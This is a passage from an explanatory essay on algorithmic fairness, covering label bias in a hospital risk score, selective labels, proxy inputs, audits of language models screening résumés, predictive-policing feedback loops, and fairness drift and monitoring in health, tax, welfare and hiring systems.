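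The best-documented case of label bias comes from medicine. Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to choose patients. Industry estimates suggest that such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a leading tool at a large academic hospital, using the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

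Obermeyer and colleagues took patients to whom the software had given the same score and counted their chronic illnesses. At the automatic threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 and white patients 3.8. Test results also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia. Selection rates would have been misleading, because Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the threshold, which made the software appear to favour them.

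The software did not use race. The team traced the gap to the label, which was each patient's total medical cost in the following year. The score was well calibrated for cost. In the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill Black patients were.

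Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of insurance cannot explain the lower spending on Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other explanations, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Black patients also had lower costs from surgery and specialists and higher costs from emergency visits and dialysis.

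To measure the effect on selection, the team ran a simulation that repeatedly swapped a white patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. To test what a new label would achieve, the team also trained three models on the hospital's own data, identical except for the label, and examined the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

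| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The simulation could raise that share further because it sorted patients by the illnesses they turned out to have, which a model can only predict.

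Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random from each score band, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health from the same bands.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. A label that combined cost and health reduced the measured bias by 84%.

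### Outcomes that an earlier decision hid

A bank knows whether someone repaid a loan only if it lent them the money. Such records have selective labels, meaning that outcomes are known only for people who received a certain decision.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, applied for loans in the past. In each group, 50 had strong finances and a 96% chance of repaying, and 50 had middling finances and an 80% chance. Loan officers approved everyone in group A but only the strong applicants in group B. The bank's records will typically show 88 repayments from 100 loans in group A and 48 from 50 in group B, but they will contain no middling applicants from group B.

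The result depends on how engineers handle the blanks. If they count the rejected applicants as failures, group B appears to repay 48 times in 100 and group A 88 times, and the model learns the loan officers' rule. If they drop the rejected applicants and ignore group, the model will predict repayment for group B's middling applicants from the records of group A's. That gives the right answer here because the groups are alike. It could fail if the officers had also relied on something missing from the file, such as an impression from an interview, because the applicants they rejected might then differ from accepted applicants with the same finances.

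Comparing the share of each group with a known outcome reveals the problem. Here, it is 100% in group A and 50% in group B. Group B's better repayment rate is another clue, because people who had to meet a stricter standard tend to do better afterwards. This clue is weak on its own, because a group with more strong applicants would also repay more often under the same standard.

The bank cannot fully learn from approved loans alone how rejected applicants would have repaid. It could lend to a small random sample of the people it would normally reject. If it assigns applications to officers at random, it could also compare strict officers with lenient ones. The lenient officers' extra approvals show how some borderline applicants repay. Courts and employers have the same problem. Rearrest data mostly describe people whom judges chose to release, and performance reviews exist only for people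 who were hired.

### Groups with few or poor records

Wang and colleagues describe a melanoma detector that matched a dermatologist's accuracy. Its developers had trained it mainly on light skin, so it is likely to do worse on dark skin. They also describe mortgage applicants from minority groups who have short credit histories. The lender has less information about these applicants, so its predictions are less precise and it approves fewer of them.

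Finding where past discrimination entered the data requires comparing each group's share of the data with its share of the population the system will serve, and counting how many of the group's entries are blank. If software treats an empty diagnosis field as "no illness", for example, a sick person who could not get to a doctor looks the same as a healthy one.

A system can fail one group because of thin data or a bad label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) presents AEquity, a method for telling these causes apart. It trains a small neural network to compress each group's records and estimates how many records the network would need to learn that group's patterns. In a test on 1,024 patients from the health-cost data, the estimates for high-risk Black and white patients differed by a factor of about 1.4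 when the label was cost, but showed no clear difference when it was chronic illness. In a set of chest X-rays, the method identified the data as the problem, and collecting more of the right images narrowed the gaps in accuracy by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis.

AEquity favours the label under which the high-risk members of each group look most alike. That makes sense if people with equal needs should have similar records, but the similarity does not prove that the label measures need. AEquity can also choose only among labels already collected.

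### Inputs that reveal group membership

Postcode and arrest history can stand in for race, and so can much less obvious details. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added a line to anonymous résumés saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni network. Some versions named Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black colleges, and others named Georgetown or Emory. Language models that screened the résumés treated the two sets differently. The gap shrank when the researchers edited out the models' internal activity associated with race, which suggests that the gap was due partly to race and not only to the colleges' prestige.

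A simple test is to train a second model to predict each person's group from the inputs. If its predictions are accurate, the inputs reveal group membership. The next step is to check whether each revealing input helps predict the outcome that matters or only the label. Wang and colleagues mention a stroke model whose useful predictors included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. These have little to do with stroke, but they identify people who see doctors often.

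Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that adding an input can make a model's predictions worse when the label is biased. Engineers often include every input they have, assuming the algorithm will ignore the useless ones. Suppose a Riverside resident and a Hillside resident each have two earlier arrests. Police detect half of the offences in Riverside and a quarter in Hillside, so the Riverside resident has probably committed about four offences and the Hillside resident about eight. Suppose the Hillside resident then slows down and commits six more, while the Riverside resident commits another four. On average, police will arrest the Riverside resident twice and the Hillside resident 1.5 times. A model that knows the district will correctly predict more arrests for the Riverside resident, but a judge who reads that as a prediction of more crime will be wrong, because the Hillside resident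 commits more offences.

In the theorem, *Y* is the true outcome, *Y′* is the label, *X* stands for the inputs already in the model and *Z* is the extra input. The simple model makes the best possible prediction of the label from *X* alone, and the complex model makes the best possible prediction, *C*, from *X* and *Z*. If both are then judged by their average squared error in predicting the true outcome,

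error of complex model − error of simple model = E[Var(*Y′*|*X*)] − E[Var(*Y′*|*X*,*Z*)] − 2E[Cov(*C*,*Y*|*X*)]

E is the average, Var is the variance (how widely a quantity is spread), and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. The first two terms give the improvement in predicting the label, which is never negative. The last term compares people who have the same *X*. If those with higher scores from the complex model do not have more of the true outcome, the covariance is zero or negative, and the extra input can only make predictions of the true outcome worse. The input helps only if twice the covariance exceeds the improvement on the label.

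We can check this with the two districts. With no other inputs, a model that leaves out district gives everyone a score of 7.5%, and one that includes it gives scores of 10% and 5%. Including district reduces the squared error in predicting arrest by 0.025², or 0.000625. Offending does not vary by district, so the covariance is zero, and the squared error in predicting offending rises by the same 0.000625.

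If the label differs from the truth only by independent random noise, more inputs generally help. Problems arise when an input affects how the label is recorded. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a rule for a single extra input with a straight-line effect on the prediction. The rule is to leave the input out if, among people who are otherwise alike, it is related to the label in one direction and to the true outcome in the other, or is unrelated to the true outcome. The data show how the input relates to the label, but its relation to the true outcome usually has to come from outside knowledge.

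They applied this to 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. One model predicted rearrest from age and earlier arrests, and another also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Nobody knows who reoffended, so the researchers simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions. The model without location predicted it better when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas offend less than others of the same age and record. The model with location did better when they assumed that these people offend sufficiently more. Whether location improves predictions therefore depends on how offending differs between the two groups, which is unknown, so the results are not evidence that courts should drop location.

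The health case is stronger because hospitals record illness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version of the data from Obermeyer and colleagues to train two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and a smaller one with 128 that left out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it enrolled more Black patients. Deleting revealing columns often achieves little, but here the deleted ones seem to have reflected spending more than need.

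### Language models that screen applicants

An employer that uses a general-purpose language model to screen applicants usually has no training file to search. The developer trained the model on vast amounts of text, then adjusted its behaviour with further training. Researchers therefore test these models as economists test employers, by submitting the same résumé under different names. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a field experiment with more than 83,000 applications to human recruiters, in which distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

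Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a similar test on 14 language models. They matched invented candidates to about 6,000 real job adverts, changed only the name, and asked each model to answer yes or no to offering a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs that differed by race, and 13 also judged 48,048 pairs that differed by sex. The table gives some of the gaps in percentage points. A plus sign means an advantage for white or male names, and an asterisk marks a gap small enough to be due to chance.

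| Model | Released | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

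GPT-3.5-turbo had roughly the same racial gap as human recruiters. None of the later models significantly favoured white or male names, and most favoured Black and female ones. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' later training first overcorrected the old pattern and then moved closer to neutral. That is plausible, but GPT-3.5-turbo is the only earlier model in the comparison.

Gaps in percentage points can also mislead. Claude 3 Haiku accepted only about a quarter of candidates, so its 5.8-point gap means men advanced at about 79% of the rate for women, just under the four-fifths ratio that US regulators treat as a warning sign. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91%, so candidates with Black names still advanced at about 98% of the rate for those with white names.

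Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps in the same direction as those in the later models. With a bare prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the models they tested showed little bias. Adding realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning contained neutral-sounding justifications and did not reveal the bias.

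Other experiments found that models favoured men. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five mostly older models to suggest a salary. The average salary suggested for men was 1% to 2.8% higher than for women in every combination of model and recruiter role. One of the models was GPT-4o-mini, which had favoured women in the test by Gao and colleagues.

The wording of the résumés may explain much of this conflict. The versions differed in description as well as in name and pronouns, with men called "decisive", for example, and women "empathetic". Keita and colleagues varied the two separately in a follow-up with 300 résumés. Male-coded descriptions raised the salary in all four models tested. A male name and pronouns also raised it in some cases, but made no clear difference for GPT-4o-mini. People who write references also tend to describe men as forceful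 and women as warm, so a model can disadvantage women through their descriptions even if it ignores their names.

In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) told six small models a candidate's sex or race and varied the job advert. Words such as "competitive" in the advert lowered women's scores, and phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered those of non-white candidates. On a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (complete separation of the scores), the effect was about 0.31 for sex and 0.65 to 0.76 for race. In the main comparison for sex, the adverts also differed in job title (a sales strategist in one, a patient care coordinator in another), so the occupation may account for part of the effect.

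The choice of task also affects what a test finds. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that nearly all of the 22 models tested across 70 professions preferred women, but suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on how researchers frame the task. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), models summarised résumés, and changing the candidate's race altered the summaries far more often than changing the candidate's gender did.

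Other differences come from the tests themselves. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit by Vohra and Ravikiran in which ties and the models' preference for answers in one position had effects as large as the demographic gaps being studied. It also reports conflicting results from India, where one study found that models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often and another found that changing names in interview transcripts had no significant effect.

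*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compared language models with Match Score, a purpose-built hiring model, on data from real applicants. For Black applicants, the selection-rate ratio was 0.99 with Match Score, 0.86 with GPT-4o and 0.81 with Llama 4 Maverick. These figures do not contradict the matched-résumé tests, because real applicants differ in more than their names. The ratios therefore reflect both the models' response to race and any differences between the résumés.

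An employer can't safely assume from these studies that its own screening tool favours men or women. The employer has to test the exact model, instructions and adverts it uses, and retest when any of them changes.

### When the difference may be real

Unequal scores sometimes reflect a real difference between groups, and equal scores can fail to show one, so equal scores need as much checking as unequal ones. In the hospital studied by Obermeyer and colleagues, Black patients had an average of 1.9 active chronic illnesses and white patients 1.2, yet their average scores were almost the same, at the 52nd and 50th percentiles. Fair scores would have differed more between the two groups.

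The best test is to measure the outcome by a method that avoids the suspected bias, as the hospital researchers did with blood tests and the speeding researchers did with phones. If measuring everyone would cost too much, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a smaller sample.

Matched résumés test only whether the name affects the decision. If decisions differ on average across many pairs that are identical except for the name, a difference in qualifications cannot be the reason. But a system can pass this test and still be biased. The hospital software did not use race, so changing a patient's recorded race would not have changed the score.

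Sometimes no available evidence can decide. The county's records show rearrest rates of 10% in Riverside and 5% in Hillside, and very different facts could have produced them:

| | Reoffend in Riverside | Detected in Riverside | Reoffend in Hillside | Detected in Hillside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal offending | 20% | 50% | 20% | 25% |
| More offending in Riverside | 20% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| More offending in Hillside | 12.5% | 80% | 20% | 25% |

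The county cannot tell from arrest rates alone which of these rows is correct, and police files do not include crimes that nobody reports. But it can work out what would have to be true for each explanation to hold. Policing would account for the whole gap only if police detected offences twice as readily in Riverside as in Hillside. If they detect them one and a half times as readily, the true reoffending rate in Riverside is still a third higher than in Hillside. People who know where the patrols go can then argue about which figure is closer to the truth.

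## Why a check before launch is not enough

A county or a bank can search its training data for past discrimination, and test a new system on old cases, before the system makes a single decision. If the results are good, further measurement may look like a waste of money. The argument for continuous monitoring is that good results at launch may not last, and it rests on four claims:

- A system's decisions can change the data it later learns from.
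- The people it scores, and the conditions they live in, change over time.
- Engineers update the system, and the new version may treat groups differently from the one they tested.
- Some harms appear only when an organisation uses the system on real cases.

All four are true of some systems, but the evidence is stronger for some claims than for others.

### How patrols shape the crime record

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur, and police use the forecasts to decide where to patrol. Officers record the offences they find on patrol, and these records feed the next forecast, so the forecasts depend partly on where police have already patrolled.

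Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduce this process to coloured balls in an urn. Suppose one officer covers two districts, Riverside and Hillside. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in Riverside and a black ball for each one in Hillside. Every day has three steps:

1. The police draw a ball at random, note its colour and put it back.
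2. The officer patrols the district of that colour.
3. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour. Otherwise the urn stays as it was.

Suppose crime is equally common in both districts, but the urn starts with three red balls and two black ones because police used to patrol Riverside more. The first few days might go like this:

| Day | Red balls | Black balls | Chance of patrolling Riverside | District drawn | Crime found |
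|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 60% | Riverside | Yes |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 67% | Riverside | No |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 67% | Riverside | Yes |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 71% | Hillside | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 63% | | |

Hillside had as much crime as Riverside all along, but no officer was there to record it until day 4. If many such urns start with 60% red balls, their average share of red stays at 60%, so the old imbalance persists. An urn that starts with 300 red and 200 black balls will almost certainly settle within a few percentage points of 60% red, but one that starts with only five balls could settle almost anywhere, depending on the early draws.

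When crime rates differ, the urn does something worse. Let *r* be the share of red balls, and let *a* and *b* be the chances of finding a crime on a visit to Riverside and Hillside. The chance that the next ball added is red is

*ra*/(*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*)

Ensign and colleagues modelled predictive policing as drawing balls from an urn. Suppose red balls stand for Riverside and black balls for Hillside. Each draw decides where an officer goes, and if the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour is added. If the officer finds a crime on 11% of visits to Riverside and 10% of visits to Hillside, patrols in proportion to crime would go to Riverside 52% of the time. But when the urn is 60% red, 62.3% of new balls are red, and when it is 90% red, 90.8% are. As long as Riverside has the higher rate and the urn contains both colours, the share of red among new balls is always larger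 than the share in the urn. They proved that Riverside eventually gets all the patrols.

The drift towards one district can be very slow. By the same equation, if an urn starts with equal numbers of each colour, the number of red balls must grow about 30 billion-fold before Riverside receives 90% of patrols. The drift is much faster if crime rates differ more, or if the software discards old records so that new ones count for more. In a simulation based on drug incidents in Oakland, California, the urn started with 609 balls for the busiest district and 379 for the second busiest. Estimates of drug use suggested that the first district should get 56.7% of patrols. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, and over 1,000 days the urn moved towards sending every patrol to the first district.

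Calls from the public weaken the loop, because residents can report a crime whether or not an officer is nearby. If reports match the true crime rates and count as much as officers' own discoveries, the formula gives the first Oakland district about 60% of patrols in the long run, only three percentage points too many. But people report less crime in some places than in others. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation of Bogotá in which districts with low reporting got fewer predicted hotspots, whatever their actual crime rate.

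Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that leaves some discoveries out of the data. When the officer finds a crime, the police draw a second ball from the urn and add a new ball for the crime only if the two drawn balls differ in colour. Suppose the urn is 90% red and the officer finds a crime on one in ten visits to either district. Out of 1,000 visits, 900 go to Riverside and yield 90 crimes, while 100 go to Hillside and yield ten. The second ball is black 10% of the time, so the police keep nine of Riverside's 90 records. It is red 90% of the time, so they keep nine of Hillside's ten. The two districts now add equally to the urn, as they should when visits to each find crime equally often.

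In simulations of PredPol, a commercial forecasting system, filtering the input also brought the forecasts close to the correct ratio without any change to the software, although they remained noisy. To use this correction, a police force has to keep a record of how likely a patrol was to visit each district. The correction also assumes that a visit reveals crime at its true rate. If officers search people more readily in Riverside, label bias will remain in the data.

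### Evidence from real cities

The urn model built on an earlier simulation of Oakland in *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016). Lum and Isaac compared police drug records with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were concentrated in two largely poor, non-white areas, which had about 200 times as many as places outside them. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents for extra policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

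That first simulation had no feedback loop, because extra patrols did not add to the recorded crime. The algorithm carried forward the pattern in the old records, and a test before launch could have revealed it. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The algorithm then predicted with increasing confidence that crime was concentrated in those places.

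Critics replied that PredPol did not forecast drug crime, and that people do not always use drugs at home. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, Lum answers that about 65% of the incidents involved possession, and that the loop would arise even if the estimates of drug use were wrong. That is right, but the loop depends on the assumption that more patrols lead to more recorded crime. This assumption is more plausible for drug possession than for burglary, which victims usually report themselves.

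*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports a field experiment in Los Angeles. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three police divisions received a daily map of 20 small areas to patrol when they had time. An algorithm picked the areas on randomly chosen days, and a crime analyst picked them on the others. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. The algorithm's areas had about twice as many arrests as the analysts', but they also had more crime, and arrests per crime were similar or lower. Brantingham and Mohler had earlier co-written the paper that set out PredPol's algorithm.

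The experiment was a reasonable test of whether the algorithm's maps led to more biased arrests than the analysts' maps did, but a poor test of feedback. The algorithm forecast burglary and car crime, mostly from victims' reports, which are less exposed to feedback. Crimes recorded on days with either type of map would also have entered the same police database, so a feedback loop that built up over months would have affected both. Semsar and colleagues point out that the experiment did not examine where patrols became concentrated after long use.

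Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found feedback loops both in predictive policing and in the simpler practice of sending officers to past trouble spots. Predictive policing was the fairer and more accurate of the two over that period, but its bias grew faster. When they trained two of the methods on all recorded crime from 2018 and 2019, the loop sent more officers to white neighbourhoods. A city therefore can't assume it knows which group a loop will harm. The mathematics shows that such loops can happen, but no field trial has yet been long enough, with enough separation between areas, to show how often they do.

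### When the world moves and the system does not

Fairness can also change when a system has no influence on its own data. In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) examined property assessments in Cook County, Illinois, where the value officials assign to a home determines its owner's tax bill. The county had long assessed cheaper homes at a larger share of their sale price than expensive ones. In its southern suburbs in 2017, a home that cost twice as much as another had an assessment about 27% lower relative to its price.

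Prices then rose much faster in poor neighbourhoods. From 2017 to 2022 they nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of southern neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. These price changes corrected part of the error, so the 27% figure had fallen to about 23% before the county revised any of its 2017 valuations.

The county introduced a machine-learning system one area at a time. In Chicago in 2021, it removed about half of the bias against cheaper homes, although the statistical evidence for this was borderline in one of Liu's two main analyses. In the southern suburbs in 2023, the same system had no detectable effect. Rising prices had already removed part of the bias there. Prices then stalled in the neighbourhoods where they had been rising fastest, which left the new valuations in those neighbourhoods too high. Liu concludes that audits should be timed to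 changes in the market instead of a fixed schedule.

A change in base rates can also change some measures of fairness while leaving others the same. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves this for an unchanged model, provided that people with the same outcome in the same group still have the same mix of features. In the invented court, the system wrongly flags a third of non-reoffenders and misses a quarter of reoffenders. If one group's base rate falls from 40% to 20% and those error rates hold, the share of that group's flags that are correct falls from 60% to 36%, which a monitor that tracked only error rates would not detect.

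Sometimes the organisation changes who gets a score. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) reports on a suicide-risk model used at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. In a typical month of its first year, staff had to screen 19 flagged patients to find one who had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide within 30 days. In February 2021 the hospital began to apply the model to a much broader group of patients, and the number rose to 136. Among patients like those in the original group, it remained about 22. A second model at the hospital, which predicted readmission, kept its overall performance from 2018 to early 2022. Drift is common enough to check for, but some systems are fairly stable.

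### Ten years of surgical predictions

The most detailed evidence on fairness drift comes from *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), a study of 1,739,666 surgical cases at US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities. Davis and colleagues trained three models on data from 2013 to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then checked the predictions by race and sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023.

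In the 2013 test data, the models already classified women correctly more often than men, by 12.5 percentage points for death, 9.6 for readmission and 9.0 for pneumonia, largely because they wrongly flagged fewer women. The differences between Black and white patients were two points or less.

Over the next ten years, the accuracy gap between women and men widened in all three models. The pneumonia model became less accurate for both Black and white patients, but its accuracy fell faster for Black patients. It had started out 1.3 points more accurate for Black patients, but apparently became less accurate for them than for white patients, by a growing margin. Davis and colleagues tested the later quarterly gaps for a trend. If there were no real trend, results this strong would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But they ran many such tests without correcting for the number, so one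 or two of the trends could still be due to chance.

The readmission model got worse overall, but its accuracy fell by similar amounts for Black and white patients, so the gap between them hardly changed. In the pneumonia model, the gap in accuracy between women and men widened, while the gap in calibration narrowed because the predictions for men had got worse. A narrower gap is not an improvement if it results from worse predictions for one group.

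### When updates help and when they harm

Hospitals that monitor their models usually look at all patients together. Davis and colleagues tested what happens to fairness under that approach. An automatic detector checked overall calibration, and when it deteriorated, a second procedure chose the mildest correction that would help. Over the ten years this adjusted the death model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. The effects on fairness varied:

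| Model | Gap | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | Accuracy, women and men | Widened | Returned to near its original size |
| Death | Accuracy, women and men | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia | Accuracy, women and men | Widened | Little different |
| Pneumonia | Accuracy, Black and white patients | Widened | Still widened, though accuracy improved for both |
| Pneumonia | Calibration, women and men | Narrowed | Steady, but later wider than without updates |

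Men were 91% of the cases, so a correction fitted to all patients mostly reflects the data from men. In the last row, the updates improved predictions for men more than for women. This made the gap wider than it would otherwise have been, but it is hard to call that a harm to women. Whoever reviews an update needs to see each group's results as well as the difference between them.

Davis and colleagues built these models for research, and no patient's care depended on them, so the study does not measure harm to patients. It is good evidence that gaps change and that routine maintenance does not reliably close them.

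Even an update intended to make a system fairer can have unexpected results. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. City staff first tried it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. It was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Engineers reweighted the training data, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants nearly disappeared. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, reported that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

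In the summer of 2023 the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. The pilot also led to more investigations, but the chance that one would find a problem barely changed. In November the city announced that it would shelve the system. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low, which would explain the extra flags but not the reversal in who received them.

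The problem appeared in live use, but another trial might also have revealed it. The city had tested the corrected model on the same older applications it used to test the original. If the city had run the corrected model in the background on new applications, and investigators had checked the results as they did the first time, it would probably have seen the reversal before using the model to send anyone for investigation.

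### Harm that a test of the software would miss

Other harms depend on how people use a system, and no test of the software alone can find them. At Barcelona Activa, the city's job agency, analysts turn an employer's requirements into search terms for TalentClue, a commercial platform, and choose a shortlist from the results. Galdón-Clavell examined about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

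Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The equal totals concealed large differences in who reached a shortlist:

| Group of entries | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time jobs | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
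| Candidates aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

Non-binary candidates reached a shortlist 3.5% of the time, though there were only 285 entries for them. People aged 55 and over were missing from the records, although they made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The agency may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data. The records omit qualifications, and 24% lack a gender, so they cannot show how much of any gap was due to discrimination, or whether the platform or the analysts caused it.

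Galdón-Clavell found these disparities by combining five years of data, but a single audit with the same breakdowns could also have found them. They therefore support more detailed audits. The evidence for monitoring is that the overall shortlisting gap between men and women fell from about 6.5 percentage points to under 1.3. Shortlisting rates halved, which alone would have cut the gap only to about 3.3 points, so something else must have narrowed it further.

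Continuous monitoring cannot explain why the gap in Barcelona narrowed, because the agency had no system for detecting such gaps. Galdón-Clavell also found no record of any deliberate attempt to close this one. If the agency had been monitoring, it might easily have credited the improvement to monitoring. The Barcelona figures are therefore not evidence that monitoring reduces gaps.

Galdón-Clavell suggests that outside evaluators could help agencies with continuous monitoring, so her auditing firm, Eticas.ai, stands to gain if organisations accept her argument. But university and hospital researchers also found, in the Veterans Affairs study, that gaps change over time.

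### Would earlier or less frequent checks be enough?

COMPAS is a weak example of the need for continuous monitoring, because nothing in the Broward County data suggests that the gap in false positive rates appeared gradually after launch. Anyone could have predicted much of the gap by applying Chouldechova's equation to a cut-off and the different rearrest rates. Before launch, Northpointe could have compared error rates in its development data, and the county could have scored people it had released years earlier. The bias in the hospital software that used cost as a stand-in for illness was also present from the start. Checks before launch are the right way to find this kind of problem, because they can find it before anyone is harmed.

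A check before launch has to test the system on the people it will be used to assess, who in Broward County were defendants awaiting trial. A manufacturer may also make its test misleading on purpose. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) cites Volkswagen's diesel scandal as a warning that companies can design products to pass a known test.

A lack of staff or data is a stronger reason to check less often. Davis, Walsh and Matheny note that small health organisations may lack the staff to monitor a model and may have too few patients to distinguish real changes from noise. For these organisations, a careful audit every year or two could be more informative than a monthly chart that mostly shows random variation.

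Frequent checks help more when an organisation learns the outcomes quickly. Suppose the invented court scores 100 defendants a month, and a shift in the system adds six wrong flags a month in one group. On average, the shift will go unexamined for six months with yearly audits and six weeks with quarterly checks. But the court must also wait two years to learn who reoffended, so by the time it discovers the problem, it will have made about 180 extra mistakes with yearly audits and 153 with quarterly checks. If outcomes took one month to learn, as they might in a welfare investigation, the numbers would be 42 and 15.

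The court can check some things right away, such as how many people in each group the system flags. A sensible compromise is to track these continuously and do a full audit when one of them shifts, when engineers update the system or when the population changes. Annual audits alone would be reasonable for a stable system with slow outcomes and few users, but a poor choice for one that learns from its own decisions or affects thousands of people every week.

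### When monitoring becomes an excuse

A promise to monitor can also make it easier to launch a system that nobody should use. In the Netherlands, the agency that houses asylum seekers tested GeoMatch, an algorithm that helps decide where refugees will live. The agency went ahead with the pilot even though documents described in Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country* warned that some of the algorithm's inputs clearly related to ethnicity and created "a high risk of discrimination".

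In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the fairness researcher Hilde Weerts says that people can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred. This is a reason to monitor, but it also means that somebody has to suffer the discrimination first. Trials without consequences for the people scored can reduce this harm, but not eliminate it where it depends on how officials respond to real scores.

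Monitoring does little to resolve objections to a system's purpose, as Amsterdam's case shows. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city consulted a council of welfare recipients and their advocates about Smart Check. In March 2022 the council said the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city had removed some inputs in response to the council's earlier comments, but it continued with the project and promised to monitor the pilot closely.

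The city kept that promise and stopped the pilot when the results were bad. But the council's objection was not based on a gap between groups. Even if the pilot had wrongly flagged men and women, and Dutch and foreign applicants, at the same rate, the city would still have had to justify screening all of them.

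## Choosing what to measure

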